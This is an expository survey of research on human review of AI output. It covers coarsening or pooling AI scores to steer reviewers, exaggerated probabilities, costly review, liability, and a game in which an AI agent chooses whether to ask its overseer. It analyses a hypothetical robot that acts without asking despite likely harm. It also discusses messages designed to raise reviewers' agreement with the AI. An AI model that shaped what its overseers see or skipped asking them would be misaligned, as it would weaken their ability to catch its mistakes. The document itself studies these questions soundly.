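In other tasks too, people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI, using AI agents to find and screen the papers and extract the data. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the pair did worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, a typical pair is at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's results.

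The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, when most of the systems in the literature were traditional predictive models. Human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. Almost none of the studies overlap, so the pattern doesn't depend on one generation of AI.

These are averages over very different experiments, so they don't give the share of pairs that fall short or predict how a particular system will do. Studies that measured the AI alone may also be unusual. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so they may have missed errors. In an exploratory analysis, they found that pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, which supports the case for automation and delegation. But this is a correlation between studies, and other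 features of those studies could explain it.

### Calibrated coarsening

Automating a decision avoids the mistakes a reviewer might have made on it. But if the law or company policy requires a person to make every decision, the designer can change only what the reviewer sees. For this situation, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose showing her only whether the AI's assessment is above a carefully chosen threshold, instead of the exact assessment.

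For example, suppose a reviewer has the fact-checkers' weights and her own check puts an action at 0.3. She should run the action if the AI assessment is above 0.70, but she runs it only above 0.84, so she wrongly blocks it when the assessment is between the two. Dreyfuss and Hoong call such a range a disagreement region, because a Bayesian with the same information would decide differently.

Now suppose AI assessments are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the screen shows her only whether the assessment is above 0.70. Assessments above 0.70 average 0.85, which is just enough to outweigh her bad result, so she runs these actions. The rest average 0.35, and she blocks them. She now decides every case as a Bayesian with full information would, although she has less information than before. This works because the message groups the assessments she would have wrongly overruled with higher ones she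 would have accepted.

But 0.70 is the right threshold only if her own check gives 0.3. If her check is uninformative, she should run every action the AI rates above 0.5, and under full disclosure she would. With the two-level message, she blocks the actions rated between 0.5 and 0.7.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that some two-level message beats full disclosure if the designer knows the reviewer's own information and the reviewer doesn't already respond to exact scores as a Bayesian would. The proof covers many kinds of bias, but it assumes that better news never makes her less willing to approve and that she interprets a pooled message as some average of the assessments behind it. Unlike the theory of V, it allows her information to overlap with the AI's.

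Usually the designer doesn't know the reviewer's information and needs one threshold for all cases. Raising the threshold then changes the recommendation for cases near it and also changes which reviewers follow the message, because "above 0.7" is a stronger endorsement than "above 0.5". At the best threshold, these two effects on the expected payoff cancel out.

The second effect is hard to measure, but often it should be small. Few reviewers will treat "above 0.52" differently from "above 0.50". If, in addition, the reviewers who follow the message have roughly the same private information on average as everyone else, the designer can ignore their information when choosing the threshold. The best threshold is then close to the assessment at which someone who knows only that number would be indifferent between approving and denying. Dreyfuss and Hoong call it the AI-only boundary. If ε measures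 how far the two conditions are from holding exactly, the distance between the best threshold t* and this boundary t̂ satisfies

|t* − t̂| ≤ Cε

for some constant C, provided that the payoff is a smooth function of the threshold with a single peak.

The AI-only boundary is 0.5 when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and 0.9 when running a harmful action is nine times as bad as blocking a good one. Without reviewers, the shop's software would also switch at 0.9 from blocking actions to running them.

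The result only compares two-level messages with each other. When the designer doesn't know the reviewer's information, whether the best two-level message beats full disclosure depends on how often the reviewer is in a disagreement region. Dreyfuss and Hoong treat this as a question for experiments.

### The loan experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited about 150 American loan specialists in October and November 2024, and 149 finished the experiment. They averaged 12 years of experience with loans. Each judged real applications from the lender Home Credit, which had recorded whether the borrowers repaid on time. The specialists saw the loan amount, the yearly payments, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in the current job. They earned 10 cents each time they approved a borrower who repaid or denied one who didn't.

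The AI had learned from about 300,000 applications. The specialists knew that it used all the information they could see and more. Adding their own judgments to its assessment did not improve the prediction of who would repay.

After ten practice cases, each specialist decided ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. They saw no AI assessment, the exact assessment, or a yes-or-no message about whether the assessment was above 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Because both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, 50 was in theory the best threshold. The other two thresholds tested whether any simple message would be enough.

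| What the specialists saw with the application | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8 |
| Exact AI assessment | 69.8 |
| Whether it was above 30 per cent | 68.8 |
| Whether it was above 50 per cent | 73.8 |
| Whether it was above 70 per cent | 66.6 |

Approving everyone would have been right 66 per cent of the time, and following the AI 82 per cent. The specialists therefore got only a small part of the exact assessment's value, and their 2-point gain from it could easily be due to chance. The message with the threshold at 50 added another 4 points, which closed about a third of the gap between the specialists with the exact assessment and the AI alone. The specialists did no better with the other two messages than with no AI, so the gain depended on where the threshold was set and not just on the message being simple.

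The specialists relied too heavily on their own impressions of the application. With the threshold at 50, they tended to follow the message when their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between about 40 and 90 per cent, and to overrule it otherwise. Most of the improvement came from approving good borrowers they would otherwise have turned down. They also decided about 7 per cent faster than with the exact assessment.

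The evidence that the message beats the exact assessment is fairly good but not overwhelming. The 4-point lead (standard error 1.7) falls to 2.9 points (standard error 1.4) when Dreyfuss and Hoong account for differences between applications. The standard error of 1.7 is about what one gets by treating all 7,450 decisions as independent, although each specialist made 50 of them. The lead was also larger among men (4.8 points) than among women (1.4 points).

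Dreyfuss and Hoong then used a statistical model to estimate how each specialist would do with each threshold. They predicted that keeping 55 per cent of the specialists at a threshold of 50, moving 30 per cent to 70 and moving 15 per cent to 30 would add another 2.5 points. That is five times the largest gain predicted from tailoring policies to the fact-checkers, but the estimate rests on ten decisions per person in each condition.

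Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) planned a follow-up experiment to test this prediction. Their registry entry, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, describes a plan to recruit 200 to 300 loan specialists and use their first round of decisions to choose a personal threshold for half of them. The other half would get either the general threshold of 50 or the policy that had worked best on average in the first round. The experiment was due to end in June 2025, but the entry was last updated that May and lists no results, so for now the gain from personal thresholds is only a prediction.

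### Why a coarse message won for loans but not for fact-checking

The two experiments differ most importantly in what people knew beyond what the AI told them. In an invented example that shows how much this matters, the AI rates 80 refunds at 0.95 and 20 at 0.6. The designer can show the exact assessments or give all 100 refunds, which average 0.88, the same message. A reviewer with the fact-checkers' weights checks each refund and treats a bad result as a probability of 0.3 and a good one as 0.7.

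With exact assessments, she runs everything rated 0.95 and follows her own check on everything rated 0.6. With the pooled message, she runs everything. Whether pooling helps depends on what her check is worth:

| What the reviewer sees | Correct decisions if her check adds nothing to the AI assessment | Correct decisions if her check is independent and right 70 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
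| Exact assessments | 86 | 90 |
| One message for all | 88 | 88 |

In the first column, her check on the refunds rated 0.6 is no better than a coin toss, so she gets 10 of the 20 right, when she would get 12 right by running them all. In the second column, she would get 14 right by relying on her check, but the pooled message leads her to ignore it.

The first column describes the loan specialists. Whenever they overruled the AI, they were more likely to be wrong than right, so any message that made them follow it more often was an improvement. The fact-checkers, however, could improve on the AI's assessments of statements it was uncertain about, and the designer wanted them to overrule it there.

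A lender that could let the AI decide would get 82 per cent of decisions right, 8 points more than with the best message. Calibrated coarsening is therefore useful mainly to lenders who need a person to decide, for example because they worry about lawsuits over discrimination. In fact-checking, the best policy automated some decisions and left the rest to people, and there was little for coarsening to improve in those.

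Both experiments scored decisions by accuracy and treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but this objective rewarded different behaviour in each. When people have nothing to add to the AI's assessment, they maximise accuracy by following it. If the aim in fact-checking had been to get people to follow the AI, a two-level message would have been best there too.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Coarsening helped in one experiment, and in the other, the three-level stoplight did about as well as the exact assessment when people decided every statement. However, nobody tried a two-level message on the fact-checkers, and professional lenders may respond to AI differently from members of the public. A more direct test would give loan specialists information that the AI lacks, such as an interview with the applicant. Dreyfuss and Hoong reported in July 2025 that they were running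 such a test.

### Exaggerating the assessment

If reviewers respond too little to the AI's assessment, the designer could show them a more extreme number. For a reviewer with the fact-checkers' weights, doubling the log-odds of the assessment would exactly offset the mistake in her decisions. She would see 0.69 instead of 0.6, 0.84 instead of 0.7 and 0.94 instead of 0.8. With the radiologists' weights, 0.8 would have to become 0.99.

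In theory this beats coarsening, because she still learns about every difference between assessments. But the numbers are no longer calibrated, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit may fade as people learn this. She would expect about three of 50 actions shown as 0.94 to be unacceptable, but would find ten. Once she understands the rule, she can convert 0.94 back to 0.8 and under-respond as before. If she instead loses trust in the numbers, she may respond even less.

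A shop employee who rarely finds out whether a refund was acceptable might take much longer to notice. But then nothing corrects the opposite error either. A colleague who weighs evidence correctly would take the 0.94 at face value and run actions she should block. For example, if the AI's assessment is 0.8 and her own check gives 0.1, she should block the action, but she would run it after seeing 0.94.

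A two-level message can work without the reviewer misunderstanding what it means. If she knows that "yes" stands for every assessment above 0.5, she has no reason to discount it. But its benefit can disappear if she learns to weigh evidence properly. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that full disclosure is best for a reviewer who already responds to exact assessments as a Bayesian would. A designer who uses coarse messages should therefore test from time to time whether they still help.

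### Training reviewers

Training would correct the mistake itself, but it has to target the mistake that reviewers are making. The fact-checkers needed to learn how often they were wrong when they felt certain, and persuading them that the AI was reliable would have gained almost nothing. The radiologists needed to give the AI more weight and to recognise when its prediction only repeated what they had already seen.

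Dreyfuss and Hoong conclude from earlier research that such training mostly fails unless it is very extensive, such as a course in statistics, and that any benefits tend not to carry over to other subjects. Some shorter programmes, however, have reduced particular biases, such as the tendency to look only for confirming evidence.

Before they could start, the radiologists had to read about how the AI worked and how it compared with radiologists, look at its output for 50 example patients and answer questions correctly. They still gave the AI's output about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Neither experiment compared trained with untrained reviewers, however, so the instruction may have helped somewhat. Agarwal and colleagues leave reviewer training to future research.

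Training reviewers also helps less when the designer can automate. In fact-checking, automation already captured most of the possible gain. The possible gain from training was larger for the radiologists, who had clinical information that the AI couldn't use.

### Whether withholding the score undermines oversight

A reviewer is there partly to catch the AI's mistakes, so she needs to know how sure it is. If the screen shows "yes" for both 0.51 and 0.99, she can't tell which cases need a closer look. The designer has also chosen the message to make her agree with the AI more often, which seems to conflict with her job of checking it.

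Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that coarsening leaves the final decision to a person and doesn't deceive her. In their experiment, the specialists could look up the threshold and the AI's past performance at any time. Lenders already use coarse messages. Software from the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sorts applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer", and lenders then make their own decisions.

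The reply answers the charge of deception, but a truthful message can still leave out what a reviewer needs. The loan specialists' own judgment added nothing to the AI's assessment, so they would have scored highest by agreeing every time, which would have made their review pointless. If a lender moves into a new market and the AI starts to make mistakes that an experienced person would notice, a message that encourages agreement could make those mistakes harder to catch. The experiment couldn't measure this effect because its applications came from the same population as the AI's training data.

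Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, gives some support to both sides. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. The article doesn't expressly require a system to show its exact score. A two-level message seems compatible with correct interpretation if the reviewer knows the threshold and how often "yes" is right, but an exaggerated probability doesn't, because it is designed to be misread.

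The requirement about relying too much on the system is harder to reconcile with calibrated coarsening, which works by making people rely on it more. A designer would need evidence that reviewers were overruling the AI too often, and that they still overrule it when they have good reason to. A possible compromise is to show the two-level message first and let reviewers click to see the exact score. Many probably would. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists choose their own display at the end, 69 of the 149 wanted the exact assessment, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI at all. The exact score was the less effective display in that experiment, so showing it on request could undo some of the gain from coarsening.

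## Costly review: when showing less makes reviewers look more

A reviewer who weighs evidence perfectly can still approve a bad refund because she never opened the customer's file. Checking takes time and concentration, and a score of 0.97 gives her little reason to do it. Coarse messages can correct errors of judgment, as in the loan experiment. They might also help with a reviewer who makes no such errors, by leaving her unsure enough to open the file.

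### When a review is worth opening

Suppose that a review leads to the right decision with probability r, whatever the disclosed probability x, and costs the reviewer c. She measures c in the same units as accuracy, so c = 0.10 means that she would give up 10 percentage points of accuracy to avoid the work. If she doesn't look, she follows the AI and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). She therefore opens a review when

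r − max(x, 1 − x) > c, which means 1 − (r − c) < x < r − c.

If a review is right 85 per cent of the time and takes effort equivalent to 10 points of accuracy, the reviewer looks only when the disclosed probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.6, a review raises her accuracy by 25 points, so she reviews the action. At 0.8, it would add only 5 points, so she runs the action without reviewing it.

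*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives a similar rule for a designer who decides which cases go to review and counts both the reviewer's mistakes and her time. There, the reviewer checks every case she receives. If she can skip the check, the designer has to work with her estimate of the burden of a review and can influence her only through x.

### Pooling two groups that nobody would check

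Suppose the AI rates half of the shop's delegated actions 0.2 and the other half 0.8. One reviewer decides all of them, and the designer can either show her the scores or pool the two groups so that she can't tell them apart.

| Policy | What she does | Correct decisions (%) | Correct decisions minus cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show 0.2 and 0.8 | Follows the AI without looking | 80 | 80 |
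| Show 0.5 for all | Reviews every action | 85 | 75 |

Pooling raises accuracy by 5 points because the reviewer now looks. She gets less information from the AI but more than makes up for it with what she finds herself. Her accuracy, V, is 80 per cent at 0.2 and 0.8 but 85 per cent at 0.5, so V isn't convex.

But the gain disappears if the designer also counts the reviewer's effort. Subtracting that effort, which is equivalent to 10 points, leaves 75 against 80. The same holds for any reviewer who follows the rule above, because her accuracy minus her effort is max{x, 1 − x, r − c}, the highest of three straight lines and therefore convex. A designer who values the reviewer's effort exactly as the reviewer does should always show her everything.

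So the case for hiding the score depends on the designer giving the reviewer's effort less weight, relative to mistakes, than she does. In the example, pooling is better for the designer if he gives her effort less than half the weight she gives it. That could easily be true in the shop. A wrong refund costs the owner money and might mean an awkward conversation for the employee, but only the employee has to do the tedious work of reading files.

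The designer could also offer the reviewer a bonus that made correct decisions worth two and a half times as much to her. The effort of a review would then be equivalent to 4 points instead of 10, and she would review whenever the disclosed probability was between 0.19 and 0.81. That range includes both groups, so she would review both with the scores in front of her. Accuracy would be 85 per cent with nothing hidden, but the shop would have to pay the bonus. Agarwal and colleagues leave the joint design of pay and disclosure to future research.

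Or the designer could require the check by having the software accept a decision only after the reviewer has opened the courier's report and entered the delivery date. Hiding the score is mainly useful for encouraging effort that nobody can observe, such as thinking about whether the customer's story makes sense.

### Why a better AI might make joint decisions worse

Economists had raised this problem before anyone measured V. In *The allocation of decision authority to human and artificial intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) argued that the quality of an AI and the effort of the person using it may be substitutes. If so, a more precise AI can lead people to gather less information themselves, and an organization may do better by giving them less precise advice.

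*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell’Acqua, 2022) presents a simple model of this effect and tests it on recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees a signal s between 0 and 1 from an AI, then decides whether to hire a candidate. Good candidates produce signals with density a·sᵃ⁻¹ and bad ones with density a·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹, where a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, the signal is uninformative. As a grows, the signals of good candidates cluster near 1 and those of bad candidates near 0. The recruiter can find out for certain whether the candidate is good, at a cost C, and does so only when the probability that the candidate is good, given the signal, is between C and 1 − C.

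The table works the model through for a cost of 0.2 and equal numbers of good and bad candidates.

| AI precision (a) | AI alone correct (%) | Candidates the recruiter checks (%) | Joint decisions correct (%) | Correct minus cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 100 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
| 1.5 | 64.6 | 90 | 98.6 | 80.6 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 60 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 26 | 96.3 | 91.1 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 12 | 97.8 | 95.4 |

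As the AI's own accuracy rises from 50 to 75 per cent, the accuracy of joint decisions falls from 100 to 96 per cent, because the recruiter checks far fewer candidates. Joint accuracy recovers as the AI improves further. The last column, which also takes effort into account, rises all the way down, so a better AI is always an improvement overall here too.

Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity that a check always reveals the truth, and says that the same tension would remain if checks were imperfect. The assumption exaggerates the danger. It also implies, oddly, that recruiters who underrate the AI make better decisions, because their distrust leads them to check more and checking can't go wrong. The fact-checkers' searches did go wrong, and their main problem was their confidence in what they had found.

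### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform and gave each of them 44 job applications for a software engineering post. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so each decision had a correct answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

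Some recruiters had no AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time, and they knew which they had. Each section of an application opened only when the recruiter clicked on it, so Dell'Acqua could measure effort by clicks as well as time. The main results use the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

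Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent less time on each application and followed the AI's recommendations more often than those with the 75 per cent AI. They were also less accurate on average, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

Measured by the share of correct decisions, recruiters did only slightly better with the weaker AI than with the better one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's regressions that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker AI and 74.4 per cent with the better one. The better AI alone would have been right 85 per cent of the time. If the firm could automate, letting that AI decide alone would raise accuracy by over 10 points compared with giving it to recruiters, while giving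 recruiters the weaker AI instead would raise it by about 1 point.

Collins also doubts that the result on accuracy would replicate. Besides giving different percentages for the two AIs, the instructions said the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The recruiters may have responded to those words rather than to the AI's accuracy. Collins is more optimistic about the result on time and effort.

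One finding also doesn't fit the model. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent more time and clicked more than those with no AI. In the model, effort is highest when the AI provides no information, so even a weak AI should reduce it. Perhaps a fallible assistant made the task more interesting, or recruiters spent time comparing its recommendation with their own view. Either would mean that something besides the value of information affected their effort.

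The experiment bears on disclosure only indirectly, because Dell'Acqua compared two algorithms rather than hiding part of one algorithm's output. A designer could in principle turn the better AI into a 75 per cent AI by reversing one in seven of its recommendations at random, but that would be risky for a gain of 1 point. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if accuracy depends only on the disclosed probability, Dell'Acqua's result implies that V isn't convex.

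### How much less the fact-checkers looked

The fact-checking experiment measured effort by time spent, clicks on the search link, and reviewers' reports of whether they had used an outside source. In Stage 1, reviewers spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it put the probability at 0.5. Some of this gap could exist even if reviewers saw no message from the AI, because statements on which the AI is confident also tend to be easier for people.

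Stage 2 provides a cleaner comparison because each reviewer judged some statements with the assessments and others without them. When reviewers decided every statement, showing the assessments reduced their use of an outside source from 69 to 63 per cent of statements, and their average time from 48 to 45 seconds. Agarwal and colleagues put the overall fall in effort at 9 to 11 per cent, though their figures for time imply about 8 per cent. They contrast this with a fall of nearly 40 per cent in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

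They also estimated how often reviewers would have been right using only the information they had found on their own. The table gives the effects of showing the assessment.

| AI assessment | Change in time (seconds) | Change in use of outside sources (points) | Change in accuracy of own information (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | −4.4 | −7.4 | −2.7 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | −1.0 | −2.9 | +0.2 |
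| Above 0.75 | −7.0 | −10.6 | −0.3 |
| All statements | −3.7 | −6.4 | −0.1 |

Reviewers cut their effort most when the AI was confident that a statement was true, but their own information got hardly any worse. The only sizeable loss was 2.7 points (standard error 1.3), on statements that the AI considered very likely false, which the best policy automates anyway. There was no sign of a loss on the uncertain statements, which that policy sends to reviewers.

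These estimates of information quality require the same assumptions as the split between overconfidence and neglect of the AI. The choice of policy doesn't depend on the estimates, because the measured V already included any harm from reduced effort and was still approximately convex.

The stoplight policy's coarser message didn't make reviewers look more. They spent almost exactly as long on each statement when they saw one of three numbers as when they saw the exact assessment (a difference of 0.1 seconds, with a standard error of 0.5). Hiding the assessment completely did increase effort, but it lowered accuracy by over 3 points.

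Automation looks even better if the designer counts reviewers' effort. Averaged over all statements, including those the software decided, reviewers spent 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with full disclosure, 20 seconds with automation and full disclosure, and 16 seconds with automation and no disclosure. The last policy saves time mainly because it automates more statements. Over 1,000 statements, choosing automation with full disclosure instead would take reviewers about 67 more minutes and yield perhaps two more correct decisions, though that gain could be due to chance.

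### What it would take to overturn full disclosure

In the simple model of a reviewer who either looks or doesn't, it is possible to say exactly when crowd-out matters. Take two equally common groups of actions that the AI rates z and 1 − z, with z above one half. If the designer shows the scores and z is at least r − c, the reviewer doesn't look and is right with probability z. If the designer pools the groups, she looks and is right with probability r. Pooling therefore raises accuracy only when

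r − c ≤ z < r.

This range runs from 0.75 to 0.85 with the numbers used so far. If z is below it, she reviews the actions even when she can see their scores. If z is above it, the AI is at least as accurate as her review.

The range is only as wide as the effort of a review, and the gain from pooling, r − z, never exceeds that effort. The same limit applies to any message rule for this kind of reviewer. Hiding information can't raise her accuracy minus her effort, so it can raise accuracy by at most the effort it adds. If a review takes effort equivalent to 1 point of accuracy, hiding information can't raise her accuracy by more than 1 point.

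Crowd-out may have done so little damage in fact-checking partly because searching took little effort. Another reason is that the searches weren't accurate enough to make pooling worthwhile. Reviewers who saw a probability of 0.24 were right 73 per cent of the time, and those who saw 0.81 were right 79 per cent of the time. If equal numbers of these statements had been pooled, reviewers would have seen a probability of about 0.53. Pooling would have helped only if reviewers who saw 0.53 were right more than 76 per cent of the time, but they were right only about 63 per cent of the time.

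Full disclosure is most likely to be the wrong choice when a check is tedious but nearly conclusive. Suppose the shop's agent proposes to delete a customer's files, and a phone call to the customer would settle the matter 99 times out of 100. If the reviewer would give up 15 percentage points of accuracy to avoid the call, she won't make it when the AI puts the probability that the deletion is right at 0.9. One in ten of these deletions is a mistake, and the call would have caught nearly all of them. If the shop cares much more than she does about lost files, hiding the exact score could prevent a lot of damage, provided that the message she sees instead covers enough lower scores to bring the probability below 0.84.

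A hump in V also requires useful checking to drop a lot over a fairly short range of scores. In the model, the reviewer goes from a full check to none at a single point, but the fact-checkers still spent more than half as long on a statement when the AI was certain as when it was completely unsure. The cost c may rise over a long day of reviews, which would make a sharp drop more likely.

### Advice aimed at the point where review starts

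Reviewers often have to do some work before they learn anything, such as finding the customer's file and reading the correspondence. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models advice when review requires this initial work. An algorithm's provider sees a calibrated score and sends advice to a decision maker, who can act at once or do the work needed to open a review. She has the final say, and she and the provider share the losses from wrong decisions.

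In this model, the best advice targets the beliefs at which the reviewer starts or stops reviewing actions, instead of preserving fine distinctions between scores. In the simple model of the reviewer, at a disclosed probability of 0.24 she blocks the action unread and is right 76 per cent of the time. At 0.26 she reviews it and is right 85 per cent of the time. That small change has a large effect, but a change from 0.40 to 0.45 has none, because she reviews the action either way and is equally accurate.

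Suppose the AI rates 80 of 100 actions at 0.2 and the other 20 at 0.4, and that the reviewer looks if the disclosed probability is exactly 0.25. A designer who cares only about accuracy can do better than showing all the scores or none:

| Policy | Actions reviewed | Correct decisions | Correct decisions minus cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the exact scores | 20 | 81 | 79 |
| Same message for all 100 (0.24) | 0 | 76 | 76 |
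| Pool the 20 rated 0.4 with 60 of those rated 0.2 (0.25); show 0.2 for the rest | 80 | 84 | 76 |

The third policy mixes in as many low-rated actions as it can while still giving the reviewer just enough reason to look. No other message rule achieves more than 84 correct decisions. But in the last column she is no better off than if the AI had given her no scores, because the extra reviews use up everything she could have gained from the AI's information.

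Yang finds that such advice can pool cases from opposite sides of the cutoff for immediate action. This happened in the first example in this section, where actions rated 0.2 and 0.8 got the same message, although without a review the reviewer would have blocked the first group and run the second. Yang also finds that the person and the algorithm together can do worse than the better of the two alone, even if nobody makes a mistake in reasoning. The same example also shows this if review costs count, since the pooled policy is worth 75 and the AI alone is worth 80.

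Shifting liability towards the reviewer reduces these distortions. Suppose the effort of a review is equivalent to losing 4 points of accuracy, but the reviewer bears only 40 per cent of the loss from a mistake. To her, the effort is then equivalent to 10 points, and she reviews only actions rated between 0.25 and 0.75. If she bears the whole loss, the effort is equivalent to 4 points, and she reviews actions rated 0.2 or 0.8 even when she can see their scores. The provider then has no losses to avoid by steering her.

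This remedy works less well if she thinks the AI is better than it is. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies a manufacturer that chooses an AI's accuracy and price, and a user who decides how much effort to put into her own judgment. If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, she should bear all the liability. If she overestimates it, the manufacturer can profit from her mistake, and making the manufacturer bear part of the liability can help by limiting that profit. It may also raise her effort, which would otherwise be too low.

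So the two models can lead to opposite recommendations for changing liability. Which model applies to a shop depends partly on whether its employees skip reviews because they have little to lose or because they trust the AI too much.

### When the AI decides whether to ask

An AI agent can also choose when to involve a person. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models this as a game in which the AI either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. Asking carries a penalty, and the human can't stop an action the AI takes without asking. Both want the same outcome, but the AI knows how dangerous the action is and only the human knows how much she would mind.

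In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator on the floor can't see this. To her, the retrieval is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She thinks that the chance of damage is 0.30, so letting the robot go ahead has an expected value of

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49.

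She can't inspect the shelf herself, so she can oversee the robot only by stopping it. Stopping is free and worth 0, so she would do it only if the chance of damage were above 430/(430 + 840), or about 0.34. If she treats the robot's question as routine, her estimate of that chance stays at 0.30 and she approves. Asking would then cost 100 and change nothing, so the robot's best choice is to take the item without asking, even though the stack will probably fall.

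The outcome is different if both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged. When the robot asks, the operator goes from a 0.30 estimate of damage to certainty, and she stops the robot. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to her having the values above; otherwise, she would want the retrieval whether or not the shelf is damaged. Asking about a damaged shelf is therefore worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. It would be worthwhile as long as the probability that she has those values was above 100/840, or about 0.12. Her initial estimate of 0.30 doesn't affect this threshold, because the question replaces it with certainty.

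Tong calls the region where this harm is avoidable the "slab". There, the AI knows about the danger and stopping would help, but the human's initial estimate of the danger is too low for her to intervene. Over many rounds she may learn from accidents. In the example, 90 per cent of retrievals from a damaged shelf end with a toppled stack or a dropped item, which never happens on a sound one, so she would know the shelf was damaged after the first such accident. The robot could also ask even though she will approve this time, so that she takes its next question seriously. Compared with never asking, this is worthwhile only if the probability that she minds is somewhat higher than 0.12, because the first question counts against the robot before it has any effect.

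By asking or not asking, the robot sends the operator one of two messages, and their value depends on which cases get the same message. If the robot asked about every retrieval, the question would leave the operator's belief at 0.30, and she would approve them all, including those from damaged shelves. In the shop example, pooling moved the reviewer's belief from 0.2 or 0.8 to 0.5, which is within the range where she opens a review. Here, pooling keeps the operator's belief just below the point where she would step in.

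## When the reviewer or the AI has different goals

Suppose the shop reprimands reviewers who run a harmful action but never notices when they block a good one. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding reprimands will block everything, regardless of the AI's score and her own check, so the designer gains nothing by sending her cases. Usually the conflict is milder. She might consider running a harmful action four times as bad as blocking a good one, while the designer considers the two mistakes equally bad. After her check, she runs an action only if the probability that it is acceptable is at least 0.8. The designer would run anything above 0.5, so they disagree about every action between those two thresholds.

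*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models this kind of conflict. Its real-life example is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to score reports of maltreatment. Reports with scores above certain thresholds go forward automatically, and a social worker who sees the score decides the rest. The worker may have information that the algorithm lacks, but may also investigate too rarely because investigations are a burden to him.

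In the model, the designer and the reviewer start with the same belief about how likely an action is to be acceptable. Then:

1. The designer commits to a rule that turns the AI's information into one of two public messages. The messages can't be more informative than the AI allows.
2. The designer sees the message and either decides the case or delegates it.
3. If the designer delegates, the reviewer combines the message with a private finding, which is either good or bad, and decides.

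The reviewer and the AI each know what the other wants and how reliable the reviewer's findings are. The reviewer makes no reasoning errors, and checking takes her no effort. The designer can't pay her to decide differently.

### When delegation is worthwhile

Xu proves that delegation improves the designer's result only if the reviewer's two possible findings lead her to two different decisions, and the designer would make the same decisions after seeing those findings. Suppose her check is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the action is acceptable:

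| Disclosed probability | After a good finding | After a bad finding | What she does | She is right (%) | Software is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.14 | Blocks everything | 60 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.27 | Follows her check | 80 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.69 | Follows her check | 80 | 90 |

At 0.4, the designer would run the action after a good finding, but the reviewer would still block it. At 0.9, the reviewer would block actions after a bad finding that the designer would still run. They would agree after either finding only at 0.6, so only those cases should go to the reviewer.

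A better-informed reviewer can also make worse decisions. If her check were right only 60 per cent of the time, a bad finding would lower the probability only from 0.9 to 0.86, so she would run every action and be right 90 per cent of the time. With the better check, a bad finding is enough to make her block the action, and she is right only 80 per cent of the time. This matters only when a person has to decide, since otherwise the software can run those actions itself.

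### Why the exact assessment can do harm

Now suppose the AI rates 60 of 100 actions at 0.4 and the other 40 at 0.9.

| Policy | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The software decides everything | 72.0 |
| The reviewer decides everything and sees the exact assessments | 68.0 |
| The reviewer decides everything and knows only that 60 per cent are acceptable | 80.0 |
| The software runs 25 of the actions rated 0.9, and the reviewer decides the other 75 under one message | 82.5 |

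The last policy mixes 15 actions rated 0.9 with the 60 rated 0.4, which raises the disclosed probability to 0.5. A good finding then raises the reviewer's probability to exactly her cutoff of 0.8. Xu assumes that she does what the designer prefers when she is indifferent, so she follows her check and gets 60 of the 75 right. A cautious designer could add a sixteenth action rated 0.9, so that a good finding puts her probability slightly above the cutoff. This would reduce the number of correct decisions by only 0.1.

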